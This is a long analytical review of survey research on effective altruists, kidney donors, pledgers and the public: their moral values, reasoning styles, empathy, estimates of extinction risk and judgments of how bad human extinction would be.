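Students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, found the AI argument less plausible (−.13), even after the researchers controlled for gender and age. The researchers suggest that high scorers may be more critical in general, and so less willing to accept a radical claim on little information. But SAT scores did not correlate with agreement with the existential risk argument, which came with nearly as little evidence. If the explanation is right, it must apply only to claims that sound as strange as the AI claim did in 2022.

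The students reported their own test scores, and some graduate students may never have taken the test, so the correlation may be based on fewer than 938 people. On the other hand, students at a selective university have a narrow range of scores, which usually makes correlations weaker than in the general population. If the result holds up, a programme that selected applicants for both sympathy with effective altruism and high test scores would be using two criteria that tend to favour opposite views of the AI argument.

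The researchers also gave students three tasks to test how they handle expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In one task, students chose between a policy that saves 1,000 lives for certain and one with a 50% chance of saving 10,000 and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second policy saves 5,000 lives on average. Students chose the option with the higher expected value in an average of 1.4 of the three tasks.

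Willingness to gamble with lives for a higher average in these choices had no correlation with agreement with effective altruism or with any of the existential risk measures. That is unexpected, because a common argument for working on extinction is that even a small chance of preventing it is very valuable. Effectiveness-focus, which should come closest to this way of thinking, had a correlation of only .08 with the choices. Three choices are a crude measure, though, and someone might accept a 50% chance of failure but reject a 99% chance.

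### Extinction estimates after a one-in-six figure

The students' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by the end of the century was 15%. The mean was higher, at 27.3%, because some students gave very large estimates. For extinction within this millennium, the median and mean were both around 53%.

The first of these numbers is hard to interpret because the students had read a few minutes earlier that some people put existential risk this century at one in six, or about 17%. A number people have just seen pulls their own estimates towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A student who had never thought about the subject might well have given a figure slightly lower than the one she had read.

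Surveys of other groups have produced lower estimates. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* found an American median of 5% for this century. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also found a median of 5% for the next 100 years among 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk, with 1% for 50 years and 20% for 500 years. The students' median was three times that 5%. Their age or education could explain some of the difference. The researchers also think the text very likely influenced the students' answers, but they had no comparison group that estimated the risk without reading the figure, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown.

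Estimates of extinction risk can shift by far more than a factor of three depending on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of college graduates, the median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages. When people from the same sample later filled in a "1-in-X" chance, after seeing examples of rare events such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. People whose answers change that much with the wording probably have no settled probability in mind.

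People new to the subject also change their estimates after hearing the arguments. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard where Soares, whose institute warns about AI, argued that AI could cause extinction. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about such arguments, 60% gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and some people may have given answers they thought he would like. Still, the result suggests that much of what the New York students reported could be a first reaction to a text, which might fade or grow after a week of reading.

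The researchers do not report how the extinction estimates correlated with expansive altruism or effectiveness-focus, but anyone could calculate this from the anonymised data they published. If altruistic students also trusted the text more, their estimates would stay closer to one in six, and the correlation would partly measure trust. The estimates also cover extinction from any cause, so they would not show what the students expect from AI.

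Just over half the students (51.3%) put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% or higher. Of these, 47.9% (about 230 students) did not agree that reducing existential risk is one of the most important global problems. This group includes students who chose the neutral midpoint, so not all of them disagreed.

Some students may not have believed their own numbers and may only have repeated what they had just read. Others may have thought that nothing could be done, or that more immediate problems come first. Many people also set a high threshold for prioritizing extinction. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, people thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before preventing it should be the highest priority, and reasoned arguments did little to change how they ranked it against other issues. The students were asked only whether existential risk was among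 the most important problems, which is a lower bar.

Nearly half of the students with higher estimates of extinction risk did not consider preventing extinction a priority, so a high estimate was not enough to make students prioritize it. Students with higher estimates may still have been more likely to do so, but the researchers do not report what share of students with estimates below 10% also declined to call it a priority. If that share was 70%, for example, students with higher estimates would be much more likely to prioritize prevention.

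### What students said they would do, and what they did

When asked about the future, 62.8% of students said they could imagine donating a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, a figure the researchers call completely implausible. Fewer said they would be interested in reading a book about effective altruism (56.0%) or could imagine changing their career to do the most good (42.9%).

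At the end of the survey, the 27.0% of students who had said they wanted a newsletter about effective altruism saw a link to the sign-up page. Only 22 students clicked it, or 2.3% of the whole sample. The newsletter gained two subscribers with New York University email addresses during that period. Some students may have used a private address, but no more than 22 can have signed up unless some found the page another way.

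More students took up other offers. Students who wanted to learn more saw a list of resources, and 12.3% of them clicked on at least one. The most popular was a free book, which 5.7% of the whole sample clicked on. Seventeen people with the university's email addresses subscribed to the newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Most of those who clicked were newcomers. Only three of the 22 who followed the link to the effective altruism newsletter already knew what effective altruism was.

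Agreement with effective altruism correlated much more strongly with wanting the newsletter among students who already knew about the movement (.51) than among the rest (.22). Newcomers may agree with an idea they have just read about without intending to act on it, whereas students who already knew about it have had time to think it over. The .51 correlation is imprecise because it comes from about 70 students.

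The researchers asked students which of seven kinds of work they might pursue if they had the skills. On average, reducing extreme poverty came first and reducing risk from AI came last. Agreement with effective altruism and agreement with the existential risk argument both correlated with interest in all seven options (.17 to .29). Studying computing or data science predicted interest in AI work about as well (.26). Men were more interested in that work than women (.16), and politically conservative students were slightly more interested than liberal ones (.10), although the students most sympathetic to effective altruism leaned left.

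In one choice involving real money, students could take their $20 as a gift card or donate it to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities. Those with higher expansive altruism were slightly more likely to donate (a correlation of .11), while effectiveness-focus made no difference. In the earlier American survey, expansive altruism had a correlation of .34 with how much of an imagined sum people would give away. A yes-or-no choice tends to produce smaller correlations than a choice of amount, but people may also have found it easier to give away imaginary money.

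## Committed effective altruists compared with organ donors and the public

Nearly two thirds of the New York students could imagine donating a tenth of their income to effective charities. Far fewer people commit to doing so, and studying those who do is a better way to learn which traits go with lasting involvement.

### People who pledged a tenth of their income

Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to charity for life. Wilks, McCurdy and Bloom (2023), in *Who gives?*, surveyed 536 people to find out how pledgers differ from others in the same countries. The sample included 294 pledgers and 240 comparison participants, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*. Participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands.

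Pledgers were more morally expansive, scored higher on actively open-minded thinking and the need for cognition, and were better at recognising fear in photographs of faces. An earlier summary of the study, reproduced in EA Market Testing's *Other data*, reports that they scored higher on both halves of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm.

The study's abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size. With groups this large, even a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations would be statistically significant, though a randomly chosen pledger would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group only about 55% of the time. The real gaps may be several times larger, but the phrase "significantly higher" doesn't establish that.

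Pledgers scored lower on maximizing, the tendency to search for the best possible option. This surprised the researchers and seems odd for people who want to do the most good. Kara-Yakoubian suggests that pledgers may follow principles instead of constantly pursuing the best outcome for themselves. Someone can also care a great deal about which charity saves the most lives and still settle for a good enough option when buying household goods. A general test of maximizing would probably be a poor way for a programme to find effectiveness-minded applicants.

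The researchers matched the comparison group on country but did not measure income. People who can afford to give away a tenth of their earnings may be richer and better educated than average, and education correlates with need for cognition. Some of the differences between the groups could therefore have little to do with altruism.

### Adding people who gave an organ to a stranger

Law and colleagues' survey includes people who donated an organ to a stranger but had no particular commitment to doing the most good per dollar. Including them helps to separate traits specific to effective altruism from those that go with unusual generosity of any kind, which comparing pledgers only with the public cannot do. If donors and effective altruists both score above the public on a trait, it probably goes with generosity towards strangers in general. If only effective altruists do, it is more likely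 to be specific to them.

The researchers recruited 119 effective altruists through a Giving What We Can chat channel, the Effective Altruism Forum and the X account of the philosopher Peter Singer. The 65 donors came from a research laboratory's existing network. All had given a kidney, and eight had also given part of their liver or bone marrow. The researchers recruited the 176 members of the public through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and chose them to resemble the two groups of altruists demographically.

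Law and colleagues published the results on moral values in October 2025 and those on reasoning and empathy in January 2026. The table shows the gaps between groups, measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a gap that is statistically significant after a correction for comparing several pairs of groups.

| Measure | Effective altruists minus public | Donors minus public | Effective altruists minus donors |
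|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income donated | 1.01* | 0.58* | 0.43* |
| Share of time spent volunteering | 0.77* | 0.63* | 0.14 |
| Expansive altruism | 0.94* | 0.51* | 0.43* |
| Effectiveness-focus | 1.06* | −0.43* | 1.49* |
| Choosing effective charities | 0.73* | 0.48* | 0.25 |
| Instrumental harm | 0.96* | −0.22 | 1.18* |
| Need for cognition | 0.54* | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.52* | −0.40* | 0.92* |
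| Bias tasks | 0.52* | 0.42* | 0.10 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Empathic concern | −0.08 | 0.45* | −0.53* |
| Recognising emotions in sentences | −0.69* | −0.03 | −0.67* |

The donors' figure for instrumental harm follows from the other two figures in that row.

Effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6% of their income to charity, compared with 10.5% for organ donors and 3.7% for the public. The standard deviation among effective altruists was 18 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical member gives. They also reported spending 24% of their time volunteering, compared with 22% for organ donors and 9% for the public. Since 24% of all hours would be nearly six hours a day, many people probably counted only their free time or exaggerated.

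### What both groups of altruists share

Effective altruists and organ donors both scored higher than the public on moral expansiveness and impartial beneficence, and effective altruists scored highest on the latter. This fits an earlier study, *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022), which compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people who had not donated. Each extra point on the seven-point impartial beneficence scale multiplied the odds of being a donor by 1.65. Scores on instrumental harm had practically no relationship with being a donor (odds ratio 0.97).

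The two donor samples may overlap, because Amormino and Marsh also worked on the later survey. Even so, the results suggest that support for impartially helping others does not identify effective altruists specifically. A fellowship that selected applicants for this support would also favour people like the organ donors, who may have no interest in cost-effectiveness or the far future.

Effective altruists and organ donors both cared more than the public about strangers, members of other groups, stigmatised people and even villains. Donors cared about their friends and family as much as the public did, which shows that wide concern for strangers doesn't have to reduce concern for those closest. Effective altruists expressed less concern for friends and family than either of the other groups. Effective altruism allows people to put family first, according to the paper that introduced the expansive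 altruism scale, but its members seem to do so less than others.

Both groups also chose effective charities more often than the public did. Each of the 16 choices typically paired a charity that saved lives, such as the Malaria Consortium, with one that improved them, such as the National Caregiving Foundation. Many effective altruists would have recognised the answer their movement recommends. Donors are less likely to have known it, so their result is more informative about ordinary moral concern. Law and colleagues suggest that people with broad concern see such a choice simply as a matter of who needs help most.

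Among effective altruists, those with broader moral concern chose the effective charities more often. But neither moral expansiveness nor impartial beneficence predicted how much they said they donated or volunteered. These traits may be better at predicting where committed people direct their help than how much they give.

### What sets effective altruists apart

The largest gap between effective altruists and organ donors is in effectiveness-focus, where a randomly chosen effective altruist would outscore a randomly chosen donor about 85% of the time. Some donors may have disliked the statements used to measure it. For example, someone who has just given a kidney to one stranger has reason to disagree with the statement that it is right to leave one person without help in order to help more people.

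Effective altruists also score higher than the other groups on instrumental harm, the acceptance of harming some people to benefit others. A randomly chosen effective altruist would outscore a randomly chosen member of the public about 75% of the time and an organ donor about 80% of the time. Law and colleagues find these scores striking because the movement's founding texts explicitly reject such harm. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that the average effective altruist would condone torture.

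Members might also score high out of loyalty to a philosophy. A member who considers herself a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, may feel that consistency requires her to agree with a statement about sacrificing innocent people, even if she would never act on it. The researchers raise this possibility, and none of their tasks tested whether anyone would harm a person for the greater good.

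Effective altruists placed less value than the public on deference to authority, purity, reciprocity, heroism and property rights. Organ donors differed from the public only on purity. Apart from their unusually wide concern for strangers, donors hold fairly ordinary moral views.

Effective altruists scored about half a standard deviation above the public on need for cognition, so a randomly chosen effective altruist would outscore a randomly chosen member of the public about 65% of the time. The gap between effective altruists and donors was 0.32, which is not statistically significant after the correction (*p* = .116). But Law and colleagues write that the two groups' preferences for challenging cognitive tasks differ significantly. They may differ, but finding out would require a larger sample of donors.

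Education could also explain part of the gap with the public. Effective altruists averaged roughly a bachelor's degree and the comparison group roughly an associate's degree, a difference of about half a standard deviation. If education correlates .30 with the need for cognition, as in the British sample that Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues studied, this difference would account for a gap of about 0.15, just over a quarter of the observed 0.54.

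Cognitive reflection separates effective altruists from donors much more clearly, with a gap of 0.92. Donors did worse than the public on these trick problems but better on the bias tasks, which test common errors in reasoning. In one bias task, participants say what they expect on the next toss after a fair coin has come up heads five times in a row. The researchers think donors can reason well but may be less inclined to question a first answer.

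Age and gender are another possible explanation. The donors were 53 years old on average and mostly women, while the effective altruists were 32 and mostly men. Frederick found that men tend to do better on his cognitive reflection test, and Law and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two groups of altruists may partly reflect gender. The general patterns remained when they compared each group with a matched subset of the public, so the comparisons with the public are more trustworthy than those between effective altruists and donors.

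### Empathy versus reasoning

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether empathy helps people care about distant strangers. Critics such as Bloom say it favours victims who are close, similar or identifiable, and doesn't grow with the number of people suffering. A photograph of one sick child can attract more help than a statistic about a million sick children. On this view, people who want to do the most good should rely on reasoning instead.

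Defenders of empathy reply that without it, many people would not help at all. They also argue that its biases can change, because people can learn to imagine the lives of distant others. Organ donors seem to be evidence for the defenders' view, since they score high on empathy and make great sacrifices for strangers.

The survey found that effective altruists tended to score high on reasoning tasks, while organ donors tended to score high on empathy. Effective altruists still had almost the same empathic concern scores as the public. Wilks and colleagues also found no clear difference in empathy or compassion between pledgers and their comparison group.

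Effective altruists did much worse than the public at recognising emotions in short written statements, such as "I forgot your birthday." This is hard to reconcile with the pledgers' skill at recognising fearful faces, which *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* describes as a trait that also distinguishes kidney donors. Language may be part of the reason, since people who speak English as a second language may find such statements harder to interpret. 57% of the effective altruists lived in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand, compared with 77% of the public sample.

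Careless answers may also have lowered the effective altruists' scores on tests with right answers. After a first screening for fraudulent responses, the researchers excluded 87 of 206 effective altruists (42%) for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address with another respondent. They excluded only one of 66 donors. If some careless respondents remained among the other 119 effective altruists, the true gaps in cognitive reflection and the bias tasks might be larger than reported.

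Law and colleagues also combined several measures into one score for empathy and another for reasoning, then tested what each predicted when the other was held constant. A standardized coefficient gives the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the score rises by one standard deviation:

| Outcome | Empathy, effective altruists | Reasoning, effective altruists | Empathy, public | Reasoning, public |
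|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansive altruism | .38* | .21* | .33* | −.06 |
| Effectiveness-focus | .16 | .42* | −.05 | .08 |
| Choosing effective charities | .32* | .41* | .03 | .12 |
| Share of income donated | .10 | −.31* | .25* | −.20* |

Among the public, empathy predicted both expansive altruism and larger donations. Reasoning predicted neither expansive altruism nor effectiveness-focus, and was associated with smaller donations. Among effective altruists, both empathy and reasoning predicted expansive altruism and the choice of effective charities. The researchers conclude that empathy and reasoning complement each other.

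The evidence supports a modest version of this conclusion, that empathic people are not generally worse at impartial altruism. It doesn't settle the debate with Bloom, who objects to using empathy to decide whom to help. An empathic person can set her feelings aside for that decision, and a survey of stable traits doesn't measure whether she did. Law and colleagues call for experiments that manipulate empathy and reasoning while people decide.

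The empathy score combined sympathy for others, awareness of one's own emotions and low levels of psychopathic traits. None of these requires taking on someone else's pain, which is what Bloom mainly criticises. On a separate measure of how distressed people become when others suffer, donors scored about 0.7 standard deviations below both the public and effective altruists. Donors seem to care a great deal without becoming overwhelmed, which resembles the compassion Bloom recommends.

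The reasoning score leaves out cognitive reflection, the thinking measure that best separates effective altruists from donors, because it fitted poorly with the other measures. The published list of the score's components also includes empathic concern, where a questionnaire about reasoning ability was probably meant. If this is not a mistake, the two scores overlap and their separate effects are harder to interpret.

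Better reasoning was linked to smaller reported donations, which is awkward for effective altruism because the movement values both reasoning and giving. The researchers suggest that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money. Good reasoners may also report their donations more accurately, while careless respondents move the slider to an implausibly high figure.

### Conflicting results on open-minded thinking

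Pledgers scored higher than their comparison group on actively open-minded thinking, but Law and colleagues later found almost no difference between effective altruists and the public (0.10). A small positive difference would fit both results. Law and colleagues' study had 119 effective altruists and 176 members of the public, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.33. The pledger study was larger and could detect a gap of 0.2, which the later study would usually miss.

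The groups also differ in that people who sign a lifelong pledge have usually weighed a demanding argument first, whereas people could enter the later study by describing themselves as effective altruists. The two populations overlap, however, because the later study recruited partly through Giving What We Can.

Open-mindedness seems less distinctive of effective altruists than they might hope, and it barely predicted agreement with the movement's ideas among the business-school students. Committed effective altruists who scored higher on open-mindedness reported donating and volunteering less.

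### Why the need for cognition might matter

Of the thinking styles, need for cognition has the most consistent support, since both pledgers and self-described effective altruists scored higher on it than their comparison groups. It could affect how people respond to arguments about extinction or AI. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* explains that people who score high tend to form attitudes by paying close attention to the arguments, while those who score low rely more on cues such as how attractive or credible the speaker is.

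Effective altruism spreads largely through books, long online posts and discussion groups, which appeal more to people who enjoy thinking hard. After a talk on AI risk, one student might work through the argument step by step, while another remembers mainly that the speaker was a famous professor. The first student may be more convinced by a strong argument, and for better reasons, but she is also more likely to notice a flaw.

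A high need for cognition doesn't by itself push people towards believing in a catastrophe. It can move them either way, depending on which arguments they meet and how good those arguments are. This is a limitation in a fellowship whose reading list covers mostly one side, because studying ten arguments for a conclusion carefully doesn't teach readers the arguments against it. People who enjoy thinking are also not necessarily good at it, so some of these readers may enjoy following a sophisticated but mistaken argument.

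Need for cognition also varies with political views. Among 8,035 people, libertarians scored slightly higher than liberals and moderately higher than conservatives. A programme that selected applicants for it would probably shift its political makeup, even if nobody asked them how they vote.

### Could joining the movement produce these differences?

All the effective altruists and pledgers took the surveys after making their commitment, so the studies cannot show whether a trait led people to commit or developed afterward, and this may differ from trait to trait.

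Moral views are probably the easiest to learn. Taking part in the movement may raise effectiveness-focus, as the scale's developers suspect, and could raise acceptance of instrumental harm in the same way. Selection on effectiveness-focus seems to explain only part of the gap in instrumental harm. The two traits correlated at .34 in the American survey, so if the movement attracted people solely for their effectiveness-focus, the gap of 1.06 on that trait would produce a gap of about 0.36 in instrumental harm. The observed gap was 0.96. Members may have learned the rest from utilitarian philosophy, or an interest in that philosophy may have attracted them to the movement.

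Impartial beneficence is less likely to come entirely from the effective altruism movement, because organ donors also score high on it without having learned it there. But the donors answered after their operations, and giving a kidney to a stranger might itself lead people to see themselves as impartial.

Thinking styles are harder to teach, though not impossible. People who often debate cost-effectiveness may come to enjoy it, or at least to say they do. Familiarity could also raise scores on cognitive reflection, because the test included the well-known bat-and-ball problem and many effective altruists read about cognitive biases. Regular survey participants have often seen the problem too, so it is unclear which group benefited more.

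Effective altruists who placed more value on group loyalty scored higher on both expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus. If they had the movement in mind as their group, the more loyal members may have absorbed more of its ideas. This can't be the full explanation, since group loyalty also predicted expansive altruism among organ donors and the public. Law and colleagues suggest that some people feel loyal to a very large group, such as humanity.

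### No reported questions on extinction or AI

None of these studies reports a question about how bad human extinction would be, how likely it is, or whether AI might cause it. The moral expansiveness scale doesn't cover future generations either. The results therefore describe who commits to effective altruism, but not whether those people give higher estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

The effective altruists in Law and colleagues' survey may not resemble those who work on AI. The researchers recruited partly through a community built around charitable giving and through Singer, who is best known for his work on global poverty and animals. Their papers do not break down the results by the cause that members support. A separate article will cover future-oriented thinking in the same three groups, and the full questionnaires and data are public.

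## Who judges human extinction to be uniquely bad

The surveys of pledgers, organ donors and effective altruists reported no questions about extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) examines how bad people think human extinction would be, and whether those devoted to preventing it judge it differently from everyone else.

Asking whether human extinction is bad doesn't separate people well. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78% said it was, and the average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. The researchers therefore used a harder question from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

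### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best outcome and extinction the worst. Parfit asks whether the bigger difference is between peace and 99% dead, or between 99% and 100% dead. He thinks most people would choose the first, but he thinks the second is "very much greater".

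A war that kills 100% of people instead of 99% adds one death for every 100 people alive today, but it also leaves no survivors to rebuild. Parfit points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. The last 1% of deaths could therefore prevent almost all of human history. Researchers say that people who find this second difference greater judge extinction to be uniquely bad.

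Parfit expects two groups to agree with him that human extinction would be uniquely bad. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of future people's happiness. Others care little about total happiness but a lot about science, art and moral progress, whose greatest achievements may still be to come. Since people in the second group need not be utilitarians, a measure of utilitarian leanings can only partly predict who holds this view.

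Many people may also want humanity to continue for its own sake. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a million people living at a time for 300,000 years to a billion living at a time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both cases. Some participants may just have preferred a less crowded planet.

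### Five versions of the question

Schubert and colleagues replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and "nuclear war" with "a catastrophe". They also lowered the death toll in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. The lower toll should make it easier to judge extinction uniquely bad, because extinction now also kills 20 more people per 100 than the middle outcome, instead of one more.

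The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions:

- **Control:** the three outcomes, with no further information.
- **Zebras:** the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- **Sterilization:** the catastrophe leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children, but kills nobody.
- **Reminder:** participants are told to consider the long-term consequences, and that humanity could recover from 80% dying but would have no future if everyone died.
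- **Utopia:** if humanity survives, it has a very long future without war, crime or sadness. If 80% die, it first recovers and then has the same future.

Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Only those who put no catastrophe first and the 100% outcome last then said which difference was greater. The table gives the share of these people who judged extinction uniquely bad and includes results from three later studies.

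| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not tested | not tested |
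| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

Parfit correctly predicted how most people would judge extinction. The researchers think people judge this way partly because they focus on the victims, and the death of 80% of people already accounts for most of the immediate harm. Replacing humans with zebras, or death with infertility, should draw attention away from the victims, since people presumably feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and less about infertility than about death. Each change roughly doubled the share of British participants who judged extinction uniquely bad.

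Other explanations are possible. People are used to hearing about the survival of endangered species, so the zebra question may make them think of conservation. And if everyone becomes sterile, the last generation will grow old with nobody younger to look after it. That harm affects people alive today and occurs only in the 100% outcome, so someone could judge that outcome uniquely bad without thinking about the distant future.

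The reminder more than doubled the share, though participants could have worked out most of its content themselves. Many had probably not considered the long term until the researchers mentioned it. Others may have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once, including how long and how good the future would be and whether humanity would recover. In the 2018 talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert called this version a very strong manipulation and said a milder description might have persuaded fewer people.

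Even when extinction would prevent a utopia, 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans did not find it uniquely bad. Some of them may believe that making people happy is good, but that nothing is lost if happy people never exist. In the preliminary survey, Americans were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.5 out of 7.

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes differently, who made up 17% of the British control group. If they are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British shares fall to 19% in the control group, 39% with the reminder and 67% with utopia, but the pattern is the same.

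The paper appears to misprint three of the British chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the observed counts differ from those expected if the version made no difference. For the zebra comparison it prints 8.82, the same as for the American sample, but the British counts yield about 20. For utopia against control it prints 30.30, the correct value for the reminder, but the counts yield about 119. For the reminder it prints 29.90, the value for utopia against the reminder. These errors understate the evidence or barely change it, so they don't affect the conclusions.

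### The American and Oxford replications

The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. In every version, a smaller share than before judged extinction uniquely bad, but the zebra, reminder and utopia versions again raised the share significantly. The sterilization version raised it from 19% to 29%, which was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .059).

The published test includes a common correction that raises the *p*-value. Without it, the same counts give *p* = .043, so whether the result is significant depends on whether the correction is used. The American data are compatible with an increase of between almost nothing and about 20 percentage points, and the British data with an increase of about 14 to 32 points. Sterilization may therefore have a similar effect in both countries, or a weaker one in the United States.

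The third sample was 196 Oxford students, who saw only the control and utopia versions. Of all the students in the control group, 24% judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with 19% in the British sample. The share rises to 37% if it leaves out the third of the group who were excluded because of how they ranked the outcomes, which makes the gap between students and the public look much larger.

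### People whose top cause is existential risk

Schubert and colleagues also gave the control and utopia versions to people committed to reducing existential risk. They recruited 196 people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and kept the 83 who named existential risk as their most important cause. They then excluded 12 who failed an attention check, leaving 71, of whom 14% were women.

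Without any prompt, 86% of those who gave the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad. Only 28 people were in this group, so the true share among similar people could be from about 69% to 94%. Even the bottom of that range is far above the public's 19% to 23%. With the utopia prompt, the share was 95%. The difference was not significant, but the groups were small and the share had little room to rise.

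This shows that committed people answer the question differently from the public, which was the purpose of the study. The researchers also suggest that judging extinction uniquely bad may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing it, but the way they recruited participants makes this hard to establish. Subscribers to an effective altruism newsletter have probably already met the argument about humanity's lost future, and may have been persuaded by it after joining the movement.

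The selection criterion also overlaps with the question, because someone who thinks extinction is only slightly worse than 80% of people dying has less reason to name existential risk as their most important cause. The 113 people the researchers dropped for naming another cause would have been a useful comparison. If most of them also found extinction uniquely bad, the judgment would seem to be associated with belonging to the movement, and if few did, it would seem more specific to people who prioritize existential risk.

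Recruiting through these channels also misses people who work on nuclear or pandemic risks with no connection to effective altruism. They might only want to prevent billions of deaths. An engineer who works on AI safety because she fears for her children could also give the same answer as most of the public. The study therefore doesn't show that 86% of all people working to prevent extinction find it uniquely bad.

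Judging extinction to be uniquely bad is also not enough to make people act on it. About one in five people in the British control group made this judgment, but a far smaller share of the public works to prevent extinction.

### The link with cognitive reflection

People who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad. The link was significant in Britain (*p* = .01) and the United States (*p* = .005) across all versions of the question, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the link.

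The researchers seem to have used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an answer change with each step up another measure. The odds ratio, also written Exp(B), is e (about 2.72) raised to the power of the regression coefficient, B. For Britain, the paper gives an Exp(B) of 0.15 and an odds ratio of 1.6, although these should be the same number. An odds ratio of 0.15 would mean that reflective people were much less likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so 0.15 is probably B. The odds ratio would then be 1.16, and the printed 1.6 is probably missing a digit. The American figures support this reading, since a B of 0.21 gives an odds ratio of 1.23, and the paper prints 1.2.

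The error changes how strong the link looks. Suppose the odds ratio applies to each additional correct answer on a three-problem test, and someone who solves none has a 23% chance of judging extinction uniquely bad. With an odds ratio of 1.16, solving all three raises that chance to about 32%, whereas an odds ratio of 1.6 would raise it to about 55%.

Effective altruists score about half a standard deviation above the public on cognitive reflection, but the link between reflection and judging extinction uniquely bad is too weak to explain why 86% of the committed group held that view. Schubert and colleagues think careful thought may lead people to it against their intuitions. Alternatively, reflective people may have read the reminder and the utopia text more carefully, which would produce a link when all the versions are combined.

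The British, American and Oxford participants also completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Schubert and colleagues put these results in the supplementary materials and don't state in the article whether impartial beneficence or instrumental harm predicts the judgment. Impartial beneficence may not predict it strongly, because someone can feel obliged to give a kidney to a stranger who is alive today and still see no loss in people never being born.

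### How much the wording matters

The reminder raised the share of British participants who judged extinction uniquely bad from 23% to 50%, a much larger change than the estimated difference between people who solved none of the reflection problems and people who solved all of them. If a programme used Parfit's question to screen 100 people like the British participants, about 19 would judge extinction uniquely bad with the plain wording and about 39 with the reminder. The answer can't be treated as a fixed trait, because a few added sentences change it this much.

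Some people may still be more inclined than others to find extinction uniquely bad, however the question is worded. Each participant saw only one version and answered once, so the data can't show whether they would give the same answer a month later. Giving people two versions several weeks apart would test this.

In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert describes people's views on how bad extinction would be as relatively unstable. He suggests this is partly because the question is hard and most people have not thought about it much. The committed group fits this explanation, because most of them found extinction uniquely bad without being told anything about the future.

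The experiments show that people can be moved towards Parfit's view, but they did not test how easily people can be moved away from it. At the 2018 talk, someone asked whether the researchers had considered a version that emphasized suffering, and Schubert said they had not. A vivid description of the 80% who die might lower the share below 23%.

### Badness is not probability

Participants in these experiments did not say how likely they thought the catastrophes were, so the results cover only their priority judgments.

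Some attitudes could lead people to judge extinction to be worse but less likely. In the preliminary survey, people who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse (a correlation of .51, one of the strongest in this literature), and so did people who were generally optimistic (.32). But optimists might also be less likely to expect a catastrophe. If so, selecting people who think extinction would be terrible could lower a group's average estimate of its probability, though the survey did not test this.

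### Where the public ranks preventing extinction

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) compared extinction with more ordinary problems. This is the journal version of the research in which Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median threshold for making prevention the top priority was 30%.

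When the researchers asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The typical participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

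People disagreed a lot about where to rank extinction, which had an average rank of 5.3. The standard deviation was 2.7, compared with 2.3 if people had assigned the eight ranks at random, so the answers must cluster near the top and bottom. Traits could help to explain who ranked extinction high and who ranked it low, but the article doesn't compare the two groups.

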